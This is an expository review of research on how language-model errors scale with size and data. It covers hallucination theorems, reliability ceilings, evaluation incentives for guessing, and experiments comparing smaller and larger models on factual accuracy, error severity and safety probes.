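
The idea that rare examples need special treatment predates these calculations. Feldman (2019) used it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why neural networks memorise individual training examples, which statisticians had long regarded as a fault. A label such as "bird" covers many species, photographed from many angles, and some combinations of species and angle appear in only one training photo. That photo might be an oddity that will never recur, or the only example so far of a combination that will come up again. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so it does best by memorising both.

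Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 groups, whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not memorise these one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. This helps explain why compressing a network, which limits what it can memorise, tends to harm rare groups most.

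Michaud, Liu and colleagues extended the counting argument from data to model size in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. They also assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. A network twice as large therefore holds twice as many quanta, and the remaining error is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power b − 1. At b = 1.25, halving the error requires a network 16 times as large. The corresponding exponent for data is (b − 1)/b, as in Hutter's model.

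"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment in which small networks were trained on a mixture of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, and rarer puzzles tended to come later, but the average error over all puzzles fell smoothly. A smooth scaling curve can therefore hide many abrupt gains. Someone who cares about one rare case might see no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump.

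The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 correct predictions by a small model into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. If quanta explained the model family's scaling curve, the group sizes should have followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The difference is within the uncertainty, but a measurement this imprecise could hardly have detected it. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of jumping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that learning might simply be gradual.

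### Exponents from the statistics of text

A newer theory derives the exponent from measurements of the text, without assuming that models learn rare cases one at a time. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that more training data mainly helps a model use words from further back in the text.

In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the statistical relation between a token and the one n positions later weakens as 1/n^0.88. Chance also produces spurious relations, of size about 1/√P in a training set of P tokens. Beyond some distance, the real relation is smaller than the spurious ones, and the model can't learn from it. At this rate, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text.

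They then measure how much a longer context helps. In TinyStories, the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as 1/n^0.325, where n is the context length. Combining the two measurements gives a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. The same calculation gives 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Halving the avoidable loss should therefore take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

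Cagnetta and colleagues then trained two kinds of language model on different amounts of the stories and one kind on the articles. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates, even though the theory has no adjustable constants. This is a much stricter test than any of the counting models has passed on language. But the models were small and could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The largest models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

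This success weakens the case for the counting explanation, because a slow power law can arise in another way. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) goes further by deriving a data exponent of one third, within the Chinchilla range, without assuming any power law in the data. If loss falls slowly for one of these reasons, we can infer little from the exponent about how fast a model learns rare cases, which might be easier or harder to learn than the loss curve suggests.

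Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the text may set a fundamental limit on how fast today's language models can learn from more data. They also mention an exception in which a different type of network, trained on artificial data built from nested rules, learned faster than predicted because its design let it apply what it learned at one position to all the others.

### When one rule covers many rare cases

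Reuse of this kind is the main objection to the counting and noise models, which both assume that knowing one rare case doesn't help with another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make this assumption by choosing the answers to the rare cases at random. Feldman's argument also depends on answers that the learner can't work out from the rest of the data. Hutter calls the counting model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, and notes that almost every interesting learning method generalises to inputs it has not seen.

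Some rare cases have to be learned one at a time. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help in guessing another person's. Other rare cases are covered by a general rule. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it because it is large and solid, and the same rule covers mattresses, ladders and fallen trees. If a larger model learns this rule while a smaller one only memorises each object separately, the larger model can handle many rare cases that were never in its training data.

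How much this helps in the long run depends on whether the model keeps finding new rules as data grow. In the counting model with b = 1.25, a rule that handles half of the unseen cases halves the error rate at once, which would otherwise take 32 times the data. But the next halving still takes 32 times the data, because the error curve has moved down without getting steeper. If each tenfold increase in data also brings enough new rules to halve the share of unseen cases the model gets wrong, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and each halving takes only four times the data. Hutter makes a similar distinction. If similar cases fall into fixed groups, the analysis nearly carries over with groups in place of cases, but if the grouping changes as data grow, the exponent can change too.

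Small experiments show that models can handle some cases they have never seen. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on skill combinations missing from their training images. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations helped more than training on more images of each combination. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) connects this ability to Feldman's account, arguing that a model can memorise rare features and combine them to handle new cases.

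However, models do not reuse everything they learn. In the experiments of *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a language model could reuse a skill only in suitable combinations with other skills. When the researchers left a basic skill out of early training, practising it in isolation later did not restore it, and the model had to practise it as part of longer problems. Similarly, a self-driving car that can handle snow and roadworks separately might fail when it meets both at once.

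A good test of whether larger models are learning general rules would be to leave an entire kind of case out of training and compare models of several sizes on it. A learner that only memorises would do equally badly at every size, so if the larger models did better, they must have learned something that applies beyond the kinds of cases they were trained on. A fall in average loss would not be good evidence, because memorising more cases also lowers it. Success on a rare case would not be enough either, because the case may have been in the training data.

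The test should also include equally rare facts with arbitrary answers, such as the birthdays of invented people. A larger model might recall more of the birthdays it has seen once, which would show better memory. If it also did better than chance on birthdays that were never in its training data, the test would be flawed. The test would show that the tail is getting shorter only if error on the kinds of case missing from the training data kept falling as models grew, and fell faster than the counting model predicts for kinds that are in the data.

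In a product already in use, a good sign would be that fixing one kind of failure also reduces related failures nobody had worked on. A cleaner test is to check how a model handles cases missing from its training data, but this is harder with the largest models because their developers would have to search trillions of tokens to confirm that a case was missing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on invented data, but then they have to show that the result holds for large ones.

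## Errors that more scale cannot remove

Rare cases slow learning, but more data eventually covers them. Some errors, however, would remain even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. Suppose two illnesses cause the same rash, and one of them accounts for 70% of cases. A system that sees only a photo of the rash does best by always naming the more common illness, and is still wrong 30% of the time. A larger model cannot do better, because the photo does not contain the information needed to tell the two illnesses apart.

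The five proposed sources of error that more scale cannot remove are missing information, facts too rare to infer, tasks no computer can solve, wrong labels in the test, and questions with several valid answers where the test accepts only one.

### What the prompt leaves out

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, states the point about missing information as a theorem. If the prompt is a model's only input, and any randomness in the model's output is unrelated to the right answer, then the output cannot carry more information about the right answer than the prompt does. This holds for any architecture and any amount of training.

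Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the right output, Y, before anyone reads the prompt, X. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling, R*, is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

R* = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Suppose two illnesses are equally common and the symptoms point to the right one 90% of the time. The symptoms reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the ceiling, R*, is 0.53, even though the best possible diagnosis is right 90% of the time. The ceiling is therefore not a success rate, and a system can reach it without ever being correct. If a blood test identified the illness with certainty, a system that always named the wrong one would count as perfectly reliable, because a doctor could recover the right one by swapping the answers.

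Majumdar also gives a lower limit on the chance of failure, but it is weak. For a random three-digit code with no clues, the limit is 90%, while the true failure rate is 99.9%. For the two illnesses, the limit is below zero, so it rules nothing out. Majumdar acknowledges that the limit is uninformative when the answer is nearly certain from the start.

The theory splits the gap between R* and 1 into two parts. The resolvable part comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as a blood test, a company's own code or a user's preferences. The subjective part comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as which of two good poems is better. Extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable part, so the subjective part is permanent. Proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have no gap. Diagnosis, factual questions and vaguely specified programs have only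 a resolvable gap, while creative writing and open-ended advice have a permanent one. More parameters and data move a model towards its ceiling but do not change either part of the gap. Majumdar identifies this gap with E, the floor in the loss formula.

The theorem does not define the boundary between the resolvable and subjective parts. Majumdar counts a user's taste in style as resolvable, because the user could describe it, but a reader's aesthetic judgement as subjective. An aesthetic judgement that the reader can explain would seem to belong in both groups.

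### Several valid answers

Some of the apparent gap comes from how tests are marked. Suppose a test question calls for another word for "big", and 60% of the people who write answer keys would put "large" and 40% "huge". A model that always answers "large" will score 60% on average, even though its answer is never wrong. If both words count as correct, the score rises to 100%. Programming tests usually accept any program that does its job, even if it differs from the reference answer. Majumdar argues that accepting more answers can't fully fix tests of creative writing, because readers disagree about which answers are acceptable.

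Majumdar looked for ceilings in practice by comparing the top scores on tests of code, mathematics, question answering and writing with how close together the five best models scored. An earlier version of the paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), lists 29 tests. On most of the writing tests, the best models scored close together and well below full marks. The same was true of Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions. On the mathematics tests where the best models scored close together, the top scores were nearly perfect.

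This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The top five models might bunch together because their developers use similar methods. The measure also exaggerates bunching, because it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had only about 32. If the best model scores 70% and the fifth best 66%, the test counts as highly saturated, but under the usual formula for sampling error it would count as barely saturated. Majumdar did not vary the size of the models, and concedes that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

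### Facts too rare to infer

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which are examples of the plausible falsehoods researchers call hallucinations.

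Kalai and colleagues explain them by comparing two jobs, writing true statements and recognising them. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and the other half are drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can take this quiz. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The model's error rate when writing then has a lower limit:

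error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of true statements / number of false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For the model, δ is the difference between how often statements it would accept appear in its own output and how often they appear in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

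The factor of 2 arises in two ways. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement at least twice as often as the quiz includes it. If it rejects true statements and is well calibrated, it must assign the missing probability to other statements it rejects, nearly all of which are false.

For example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It gets only the true statements in the quiz wrong, an error rate of 50%. By the formula, its error rate when writing is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess at the date would be wrong.

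For facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This follows from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a text appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably be of birthdays that the text has not covered. A well-calibrated model trained on that text should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that matter when there is little data, so the minimum error rate in this example is about 19% with a billion training examples but only about 8% with a million.

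A larger model cannot get below this error floor, but more data can lower it, because more text may include the missing birthdays. The share of facts still missing equals the error rate of Hutter's counting learner, so it falls slowly as data grow, and the only permanent limit comes from facts that nobody ever writes down.

Many hallucinations have other causes. Most books and articles appear many times in training data, so the theorem does not explain why models have often invented references. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. It reads tokens instead of letters, and a related model that spells the word out first gets the count right. Some designs do have a minimum error rate that more data cannot lower. Kalai and colleagues describe an old type of model that chooses each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it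 and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model has to complete them in the same way and cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". A model that reads the whole sentence does not have this problem.

### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that uses a list of known answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates.

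Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to avoid the theorem's lower limit on errors, because a well-calibrated model outputs the phrase only as often as it appears in the text. To avoid the limit, the model has to output "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess, which makes it miscalibrated. In the birthday example, if the model puts all its probability on "I don't know", δ becomes 1 and the lower limit on its error rate drops below zero.

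Developers can teach this after pretraining, but most tests discourage it by giving no credit for admitting ignorance. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
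| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it left more questions unanswered, not because it was less able to answer them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

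They also tried a simple way to make models abstain more. A model answered each question twice and gave an answer only if it judged that the two agreed. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This is a good trade wherever errors do serious harm, but some errors remain because a model can make the same mistake twice. Without this check, and with a penalty of three points per error stated in the instructions, GPT-5 and three other leading models of 2025 scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

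Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were given invented microbe species to classify and could answer "NA" for any unknown species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the larger GPT-5, so size is not the only factor. The test measures caution rather than knowledge, because a model that answered "NA" every time would get a perfect score.

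### Tasks that cannot be computed

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Running a program will show that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Other tasks are possible in principle but take too long. A well-encrypted message may have only one correct decryption, so Majumdar's ceiling for it is 100%, but finding that decryption without the key could take longer than anyone can wait.

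Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) took an argument of this kind further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list all the models in some class and construct a task that each one gets wrong. If the first model answers "yes" to the first question, the right answer is defined as "no". The second question is set against the second model in the same way, and so on down the list. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the theorems show that every such class has a task on which all its models fail at least once, and that every single model has a task on which it fails infinitely often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens this to one task on which every model fails infinitely often.

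None of these theorems shows how often a model fails on tasks that people care about. Their proofs construct a task specifically so that the models fail on it. Even infinitely many failures can be a tiny share of cases. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten among the first billion whole numbers. A model that failed only on powers of ten would be right on 99.999999% of those billion numbers.

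Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate, using an earlier version of the birthday theorem without prompts or "I don't know" responses. Whatever the training method, for at least 99% of randomly drawn training sets, the rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once in training, minus the model's miscalibration. The bound covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, not facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training data. A developer could use only the second claim to estimate how many nines of reliability to expect.

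### When the test is wrong

An apparent floor may also come from errors in the answer key. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) put the best models' accuracy on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, at about 99.9%, or about ten errors on the 10,000 test images. Gwern replied that this was "pretty much 100%", because some of the digits are hopelessly ambiguous and others have the wrong label. Gwern added that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has the same problem.

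Gwern did not know how many of the remaining errors were real, but even a few wrong labels can make a large improvement look small. Suppose ten of the 10,000 images are labeled wrong. A model that misreads ten of the other images scores 99.80%, and one that misreads only one of them scores 99.89%. The second model makes a tenth as many real errors, but its score is only 0.09 points higher. A model that read every image correctly would score 99.90%, and one that scored higher would probably have learned some of the labeling mistakes.

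In the same discussion, Ivan Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines of accuracy on MNIST if they said "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another commenter doubted that networks could do this well on harder tasks. MNIST's test set is too small to confirm Vendrov's guess, because even a perfect score on its 10,000 images would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.03%, which is between three and four nines. alyssavance replied to Gwern that 99.9% accuracy may be as good as perfect for reading digits but is nowhere near enough for operating heavy machinery.

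### Which floors remain

Tools and clarifying questions can supply a right answer, while abstaining only avoids a wrong one:

| Source of the error | How to get a right answer | Does abstaining avoid the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the prompt | Ask the user, run a test or search | Yes |
| Rare fact that someone has written down | Search | Yes |
| Fact that nobody has recorded | No way | Yes |
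| Problem that no computer can solve in time | No way | Yes |
| Matter of taste with no fixed answer | No way | Yes, if a person decides instead |
| Valid answer that the test marks wrong | Correct the test | No |

The first two rows probably cover a large share of everyday errors, so a model that can use a search engine and question the user could avoid many errors that a model on its own cannot. But the model has to notice that it lacks information, and the negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that the models of 2025 often did not. Scale could still help here if larger models are better at recognising what they don't know.

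Abstaining also leaves the work undone, and in a moving car there may be no time to hand control to a person. If a parked van hides the pavement, no system can tell whether a child is about to step out from behind it, but the car still has to do something. Vendrov points out that human drivers avoid disaster in such situations by acting cautiously rather than by seeing more accurately, slowing down when they don't understand what is ahead.

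## Experiments comparing smaller and larger models

Theory can show only which errors might survive scaling. To find out which ones do, researchers give the same tasks to smaller and larger models and compare the mistakes.

### Easy questions and confident wrong answers

The best-known comparison, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023. They came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The models answered every question in 15 wordings, producing about 4.2 million answers.

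Zhou and colleagues also surveyed people to estimate how hard each question would seem. They hoped to find a range of easy questions that the larger models always got right, since users could then trust a model within that range. Larger models got more answers right, but mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. The only clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

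Some of the "easy" questions may not have been easy. The difficulty score is the percentage of people expected to fail, and all three sample questions about cities score above 91. The addition and anagram questions provide better evidence, because the easiest of them are simple.

The study also separated wrong answers from unanswered questions. Suppose a small model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, 20 wrong and leaves 60 unanswered, while a larger one gets 50 right, 45 wrong and leaves five unanswered. The larger model is much more accurate but also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern among models that had only been pretrained. Models further trained to follow instructions left even fewer questions unanswered and gave more wrong answers.

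The small models' non-answers, however, were often text that did not address the question, so they did not reflect caution. This matters in practice because users notice nonsense more easily than a plausible mistake, and people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. GPT-5-mini left many SimpleQA questions unanswered, so newer models need not answer everything.

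### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A long answer can become less accurate as it goes on. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) asked 11 open models from three families for long factual answers. A Claude model split the answers into separate claims and checked each one against web pages.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rate rises by a larger percentage between the start and the end of an answer. In biographies, this percentage increase was about 39 times as large for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as for one with 1.7 billion.

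Much of that difference is arithmetic. The smaller model's error rate was already 90% at the start, so it could rise by at most 11% before reaching 100%. The larger model started at 14% and had far more room to get worse. It ended at about 45%, less than half the smaller model's 95%. On LongFact++, a set of questions about many subjects, the larger Qwen3 models also made fewer errors at both ends of an answer:

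| Parameters | Supported claims, whole answer | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37% | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| 4 billion | 59% | 27% | 49% | 87% |
| 8 billion | 65% | 21% | 42% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 69% | 19% | 34% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 11% | 28% | 153% |

Larger models lose more accuracy over the course of an answer, even when measured by the odds of an error, which is a fairer measure. Those odds rise about 1.5-fold during an answer for the smallest model and about threefold for the largest. Most of the difference between models appears between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

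Overall accuracy did not always rise with model size. On 48 topics taken from real conversations with chatbots, 37% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims were supported, compared with 42% for the 14-billion-parameter model. By the end of an answer, the largest model was wrong about 85% of the time, only slightly better than the smallest at 92%.

Chakrabarti thinks errors snowball because a model that has written something false goes on to build on it. In answers with both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an error 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% of the time after a false one. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74% and 80%. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but the improvement was much greater after a true claim.

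These figures alone don't prove that one error causes the next. Errors would also cluster near the end if a model opened with famous facts and moved on to obscure ones. An experiment by Chakrabarti gives better evidence. It used a larger model to find points where a smaller one was about to write something to which the larger one gave a very low probability, and made the most extreme of these choices rarer. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. The method needs a better model, so Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

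Snowballing also makes errors harder to detect. One common signal of an error is that a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. This signal was 28% to 34% weaker for errors that followed another error than for the first error in a run.

### How serious the remaining errors are

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored answers by the severity of their errors, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for one that is largely made up. A simple error count would treat a date that is one year off the same as an invented court ruling. The study put 10,000 AI-written questions to 21 open models. Other AI models scored the answers, and three people rated a sample of 519.

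Wang borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. With each additional point of severity, the number of errors at or above that severity falls by a factor of 10 to the power b. If b is 1 and a model makes 100 errors of severity 2 or more, about ten of them will have a severity of 3 or more. A smaller b means a larger share of the errors are severe. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within five percentage points of each other but the values of b clearly differed.

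The main example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are much more severe. However, Wang fitted the formula only to errors above a cutoff, which was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral in the fits to the full data. The AI judges' scores imply that both models make about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million answers. A direct count of such errors is better evidence for the general claim, because the counts differed significantly in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates.

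The measured effect of model size also depends on the cutoff. Larger models tended to have a smaller b, with a rank correlation of −0.86 on human ratings and −0.56 on the AI judges' scores. When every fit to the AI judges' scores started at severity 1.5, that correlation became +0.84. It is therefore unclear whether larger models' errors are more severe on average.

The number of severe errors per answer is more useful to someone choosing a model. These are the figures for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

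| Parameters | Answers with any error | Errors of severity 3 or more, per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 39% | 62,742 |
| 12 billion | 63% | 8,509 |
| 27 billion | 63% | 5,801 |

Severe errors fell by a factor of 11, while the overall error rate rose. Both trends may be partly artefacts of the scoring. The second AI judge often failed to score small models' answers, so small slips were more likely to be missed and there was no second score to moderate a harsh one. The AI judges were also too strict. In a check of 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only about a fifth of their "severe" ratings.

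### Do the same inputs fail?

A larger model could fix many errors while introducing others. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah looked for this in 90 small networks that sort photographs into 100 categories (*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, 2026). They trained each size of two network designs five times from different random starts and tested every network on the same 10,000 images.

In the simpler design, the error rate fell from 58% with 22,000 parameters to 25% with 4.7 million. Of all the images that either the smallest or the largest network got wrong, both got 35% wrong. Alnemari and colleagues conclude that size changes which inputs fail, and not just how many. Their percentages translate into roughly these numbers of images:

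| Which network got the image wrong | Images |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,150 |
| Only the smallest | 3,680 |
| Only the largest | 320 |

The smallest network therefore also made about 87% of the largest network's errors. The overlap is low mainly because the smallest network made many more errors. Some of the 320 new errors may be due to chance, since retraining the smallest network from another random start fixed about 17% of its errors and introduced about as many others. Scaling mostly removed errors here, but a larger model will probably still fail on a few inputs that the smaller one handled correctly.

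Accuracy rose from 10% to 53% on the five hardest categories and from 78% to 94% on the five easiest. The hard categories gained more percentage points, but their error fell by only about half, while error on the easy categories fell by almost three quarters. Every category had the same number of training images, so the hard categories were no rarer than the easy ones, and the experiment provides little evidence about how model size affects rare cases.

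The second design, MobileNetV2, seemed to level off. Going from 9 million to 20 million parameters raised its accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, to 70.2%. But the simpler design reached 75.3% with less than a quarter as many parameters, so the plateau came from MobileNetV2's design or training, not from the images.

### A steady decline in detecting false statements

Some of the cleanest evidence that scale reduces errors comes from probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of problems such as false statements or harmful requests. Developers use them to monitor models cheaply. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples per task.

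One task was to recognise false statements. The probes saw pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". The error measure is the chance that a probe rates a random true statement as more likely to be false than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056. The fitted formula, with N in billions of parameters, is

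error = 0.15 / N^0.22

Doubling a model's size cuts its error rate by about 14%. At that rate, halving the error rate takes a model about 23 times as large, and cutting it by 90% takes one about 35,000 times as large. The effect depends heavily on the model family, with a doubling cutting the error rate by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3.

As in the Chinchilla law, increasing one resource lowers the error floor for the other. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formulas give an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labelled examples and about 0.10 with a million. Beyond a million, more examples would hardly help, but a larger model would. Larger models also need fewer examples. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 to bring its error halfway down from the level of guessing to its floor, and the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240.

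Wu and Wei tested the formulas by fitting them to smaller models and predicting the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. That is accurate enough to plan a monitoring system but not to detect a floor at, say, 0.01. A good probe also shows only that the model's internal activity contains information about what is true, so the model may still write something false.

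### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, which researchers often model with an explicit limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often they solved 1,000 problems that were not used in training. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

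They describe the success rate, R, after an amount of training compute, C, with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᵏ)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the asymptote, or ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets the curve's steepness. For example, suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, with k equal to 1. It reaches 45% after 1,000 hours, 57% after 10,000 and 59.7% after 100,000. It would still fail at least 40% of the time with any amount of further training of this kind.

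In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well and put the ceiling at 64.5%. But the ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of training problems and training method, and several changes moved it:

- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison.
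- A different formula for turning rewards into updates raised it by a large margin.
- Longer answers during training, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.
- Larger batches, meaning more problems per update, also raised it.
- A much larger model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the 8-billion model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

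Other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The effects of the choices also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues started from their best method and undid one improvement at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Estimates of the ceiling varied by up to about two percentage points between repeated runs of the same method.

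The estimated ceiling depends much more on the type of curve fitted. A power law fitted to the first half of the long run put the ceiling at 100%, and leaving out more of the early training lowered this to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. Khatri and colleagues reject the power law because the measured success rate levelled off near 65%. Their program for fitting the sigmoid allowed only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned 100%, though its estimate was not close to either limit.

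Most training runs may stop too early to reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute available to most projects. Several groups therefore use a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This formula and the one with a plateau both fitted the data very well, and in mathematics both gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute used in the fit. The simpler formula must fail eventually, because it would take the success rate above 100%. A good fit to either formula therefore does not show whether a ceiling exists or where it is.

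### How much size it takes to halve the error

Studies that report average error at several model sizes can be compared on a common scale. The last column below uses the published exponents for the images and probes. Its figures for the long answers by Qwen3 models are rough because they are based on an assumed power law between the smallest and largest models.

| Task | Parameters | Average error | Increase in size that halves the error |
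|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images, simpler design | 22,000 to 4.7 million | 58% to 25% | 85 times |
| Long answers, biographies | 0.6 to 32 billion | 91% to 35% | 18 times |
| Long answers, LongFact++ | 0.6 to 32 billion | 63% to 25% | 19 times |
| Long answers, topics from real chats | 0.6 to 32 billion | 84% to 63% | 17,000 times |
| Recognising false statements, Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 18% to 5.6% | 23 times |

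Average error falls in every row, but it falls by far the most slowly on the topics from real chats. Half of those topics have no Wikipedia page, so the slower decline is what we would expect if larger models still struggle with facts that are rare in their training data. The figure of 17,000 could easily be wrong by a large factor, because there were only 48 topics and the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one.

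The remaining errors differ by task. In the image networks, the large network's errors are mostly a subset of the small network's. In long answers, errors cluster towards the end and after other errors. In the older chatbots, the remaining errors were more often plausible answers than obvious failures. A developer who knows only the average error would not know whether to shorten the answers, train the model to decline more questions or collect more examples of the hardest categories.

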